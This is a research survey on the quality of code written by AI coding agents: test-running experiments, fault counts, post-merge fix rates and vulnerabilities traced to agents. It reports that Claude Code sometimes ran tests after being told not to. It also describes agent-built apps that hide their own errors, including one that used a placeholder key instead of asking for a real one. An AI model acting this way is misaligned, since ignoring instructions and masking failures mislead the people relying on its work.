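Agents test their code many times while fixing a single bug. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted the test runs in 7,745 public logs of agents working on SWE-bench problems. Agents averaged 8.8 runs per task, from 2 for one agent with GPT-5.2 to almost 19 for another with Claude 4 Sonnet. About 58% of the runs ended without a failure. The count doesn't show how often agents use a fuzzer or a race detector.

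### Repairs with and without running code

To measure how much these runs help, Lin and colleagues gave 200 of the problems to Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. Each agent tried every problem under five sets of rules, for 3,000 repair attempts in all. Under the strictest rules, the agent was told not to run tests and worked in a sandbox without the project's libraries. The loosest rules imposed no limit.

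| Agent | Problem set | Solved without running tests, of 100 | Solved with unlimited runs, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex | SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex | SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents' success rate was on average 1.25 percentage points lower under the ban, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the ban, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time. It sometimes ran tests anyway, so Lin and colleagues repeated one condition with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then solved 63 problems, compared with 67 when it could run anything.

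With 100 problems per comparison, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. A formal test showed the two conditions were equivalent in only one of the six rows. The problems were also fairly easy to repair, since more than half of the commercial agents' attempts took a single edit. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training. Lin and colleagues point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared, but the fixes behind those problems were already public.

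The agents' own tests had usually passed even on problems they failed under both the strictest and the loosest rules. Among such problems where the agent tested its patch, Claude Code had a passing run in 81% and Codex in 100%. The measure is loose, because one passing run at any point counts, and the paper's tables give different totals for these problems. Still, a passing run did not mean that the agent had fixed the bug.

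SWE-bench grades ordinary functional behaviour, so these results provide little evidence about how much running code helps when the fault is a race condition or an input that the code processes slowly. Lin and colleagues suggest that running code may help more with performance and security work.

### Which faults developers report

Developers sometimes blame a tool by name when they fix a bug, in messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched public GitHub projects for commits (saved sets of changes) with such messages from January 2022 to October 2025. Of the 914 commits they found, 230 fixed AI-written code. The researchers also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. The table gives the number of reports of some kinds of fault.

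| Kind of fault | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a function or attribute that doesn't exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |
| Unsuitable algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 |
| Missing edge case | 13 | 25 | 6 |
| Performance or resource problem | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| Incorrect synchronisation between threads | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Infinite loop | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The commit count does not show that agents rarely write races or endless loops, because it includes a fault only if someone notices it, traces it to the AI tool and names the tool in the commit message. A call to a missing function fails as soon as the line runs, while a lost update leaves a counter slightly wrong and may never be noticed.

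The counts also depend on where the researchers looked. Unsuitable algorithms came up 54 times in conversations but 7 times in commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose whole approach is visibly wrong. Performance accounted for about 4% of all reports. Of the 20 interviewees, 13 mentioned it, but the interviewers had asked about it directly.

Static analysers can find faults that nobody has reported. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran three analysers on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89% were code smells, meaning style or design problems that make code harder to maintain. About 23% of the issues they tracked were still in the latest version of the project.

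One security example from Liu and colleagues shows how much a warning can overstate the danger. In a project called hysteria2, code from Copilot ran a command through the system shell, a known injection risk. But the line they print passes the shell a fixed command, so an attacker could not change it.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) applied Semgrep to 675 security-related pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. Of these, 104 introduced at least one warning. Even in this security work, the most common warning was for an inefficient regular expression, like `^(a+)+$`, which might let an attacker stall the program.

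*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) compared five agents on 1,210 merged bug fixes. Some agents introduced more issues than others, mostly because their changes were larger.

### How often merged changes need a fix

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for repairs instead of warnings. They followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days and searched for later pull requests that fixed them. Two annotators labelled a sample of the candidate fixes, and a language model judged the rest. A person checked a sample of the fixes the model accepted and found that about 90% were real.

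Of the agents' merged changes, 4.5% needed a fix within 30 days. Over a shared period in the first half of 2025, the rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the change also wrote the fix in about 70% of cases.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also found that commits with likely AI involvement were smaller than matched human commits but needed more changes afterwards.

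The difference between agents and people is real but modest, and these agents are more than a year old. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't sort the fixes by type of fault. Half of the fixes they counted arrived within the first week, so the study mainly measures faults that show up quickly.

### Applications that hide their own errors

Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit in 2025. They recorded every failure they met and sorted the hundreds of cases into nine patterns. One pattern was code that catches an error and hides it.

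In a journal application, the user clicks a button to summarise an entry and the request fails. The agent's code catches the error and writes it to a developer console, but leaves "Generating…" on the screen. The application appears to hang, although it has finished handling the request. In another case, the agent uses a placeholder key for an outside service instead of asking for a real one. Every call fails, and the application displays a stock sentence in place of the summary.

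A test that only checks for a crash, or for some text on the screen, would pass in both cases. A better test makes the service fail and requires an error message within a few seconds.

Other faults gave wrong answers only for some inputs. One shop was supposed to take 10% off any order above $40, but an agent's code might instead take 10% off each item above $40. Both rules give $45 for a single $50 item, so a test with only that item would miss the mistake. For two $30 items, the correct total is $54, but the agent's version charges $60.

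The lab also saw agents expose private data, and they made more mistakes as the number of files grew. The lab doesn't give a count for each pattern or compare the agents with human programmers, so its study is better evidence of how agents' applications fail than of how often. Claude and Cline used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

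Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts published vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. It lists 78 between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity. According to *About Vibe Security Radar*, the system starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced it. It then looks for an AI tool's signature on that earlier commit, and a language model checks whether the commit caused the flaw.

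Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count of such vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. AI-written code may have become less secure, or there may just have been more of it.

The lab linked about one in 600 of the 46,831 advisories it scanned to AI tools. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the system could trace, and many AI-written commits carry no signature. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, a project with more than 300 security advisories that appears to be largely AI-written. The lab could confirm only about 20 cases there because most traces of the tools are gone.

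### An outage and two security holes

Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes an outage at sketch.dev, which makes a coding agent. While moving a block of code from one file to another, a language model changed `break`, which leaves a loop, to `continue`, which starts the loop's next pass. When an error occurred, the code should have logged it and left the loop. Instead it looped forever, and the system crashed.

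A test in which no error occurs never reaches the changed word. Schneier doesn't list which tests the change passed, but a reader commenting under his post notes that the team had relied on reviewing the code by hand. Version-control tools often show moved code as one block deleted and another added, so a reviewer can easily miss one changed word. Comparing the two blocks automatically would have revealed it, and so would a test that triggered the error and set a time limit.

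The other two cases are entries in the radar. Both are flaws in released software rather than recorded outages. The evidence that the tool wrote the code is its signature on the commit and the language model's check.

The signature in MyTube was Claude Code's. Someone who had not logged in could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a credential that replaces a password. A test that registers a passkey for a legitimate user would pass whether or not the program checks who is making the request. The missing test would send the same request without logging in and pass only if the program refused it.

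In PDFME, a library for creating PDF files, the signature on the faulty code was Devin's. A small compressed section of a PDF could expand until it used up the machine's memory. The compression format can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 4-megabyte file could need around 4 gigabytes. Tests with ordinary documents wouldn't use nearly that much memory. The usual defence is to stop decompressing when the output reaches a size limit, which a test can check with a small limit and a small file.

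The radar doesn't record which tests either project had run, so these cases don't show how thoroughly the agents had tested.

### A human bug that lasted nine years

People write faults like these too, and some last much longer. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes one in Bloch's own code, the overflow in Java's binary search. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by checking the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. Bloch's code computed the middle position as (low + high) / 2.

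A Java `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program uses binary search to find the last element in an array of 1.2 billion. On the fourth pass, `low` is 1,050,000,000 and `high` is 1,199,999,999. The program adds them to find the middle, but the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program stops with an error because arrays have no negative positions. Calculating the middle as `low + (high − low) / 2` avoids the problem.

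The bug lasted about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bloch had learned the method from Jon Bentley, whose book *Programming Pearls* contained the same mistake for two decades. Bentley had proved his version correct and tested it. The proof treated the middle as the true average of the two positions, which holds for mathematical integers but not for a computer's integers. The tests didn't reveal the error because it required arrays of about a billion elements, which were inconceivable in the 1980s.

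Bloch's post first suggested a fix for C and C++ that the language standards didn't guarantee would work. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

One famous bug shows how long a fault can survive in widely used code, though it doesn't establish a human error rate. By comparison, there has been very little time for the rarer faults in AI-written code from 2025 to appear.

### Twice the output without a larger share of reverts

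The best evidence against a sudden collapse in quality comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end of that period the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

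Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Their share would have grown if much of the new code had been broken. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days.

These results make it unlikely that the extra code was full of obvious faults. They are much weaker evidence about hidden ones, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of about 1.4, but total output grew faster, so reverts fell as a share of it. Bug-fix pull requests grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. The researchers can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

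A revert also requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. If the download worker's slow memory leak crashed a server, an engineer might just restart the server, and a later repair would probably add a few lines rather than remove the worker.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they didn't measure outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain.

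The higher fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found doesn't contradict this. They compared agents with people in open-source projects, and the agents mostly used earlier models. A fix is also a more sensitive sign of trouble than a revert.

### Late detection, unclear authorship and missing totals

Even a simple fault can go unnoticed for a long time. Liu and colleagues describe a Copilot commit in Intel's librealsense project that replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it. Running that line always causes an error, yet the project took more than three weeks to fix it. A race condition that needs unusual timing, or a leak that appears only after months of use, could easily go undetected in a 30-day study.

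Less human review may lengthen these delays. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. They usually reviewed a smaller share of those with traces of AI, with a median gap of 8.1 points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others.

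Authorship is hard to establish because a developer can commit an agent's code under their own name. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carried any marker. If a study counts unmarked agent code as human-written, agent and human code will look more alike than they are. Studies that rely on markers also cover only the tools and developers that leave them, and these may work differently from the rest.

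Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much code agents wrote, even if every fault is recorded. Suppose agents introduced 25% of a project's known vulnerabilities. Their code would have about a third more vulnerabilities per line than the human code if they wrote 20% of the project, but half as many if they wrote 40%. The radar's 78 cases could reflect a higher or lower rate than human code, because nobody knows how much of the code behind those 46,831 advisories came from an AI tool.
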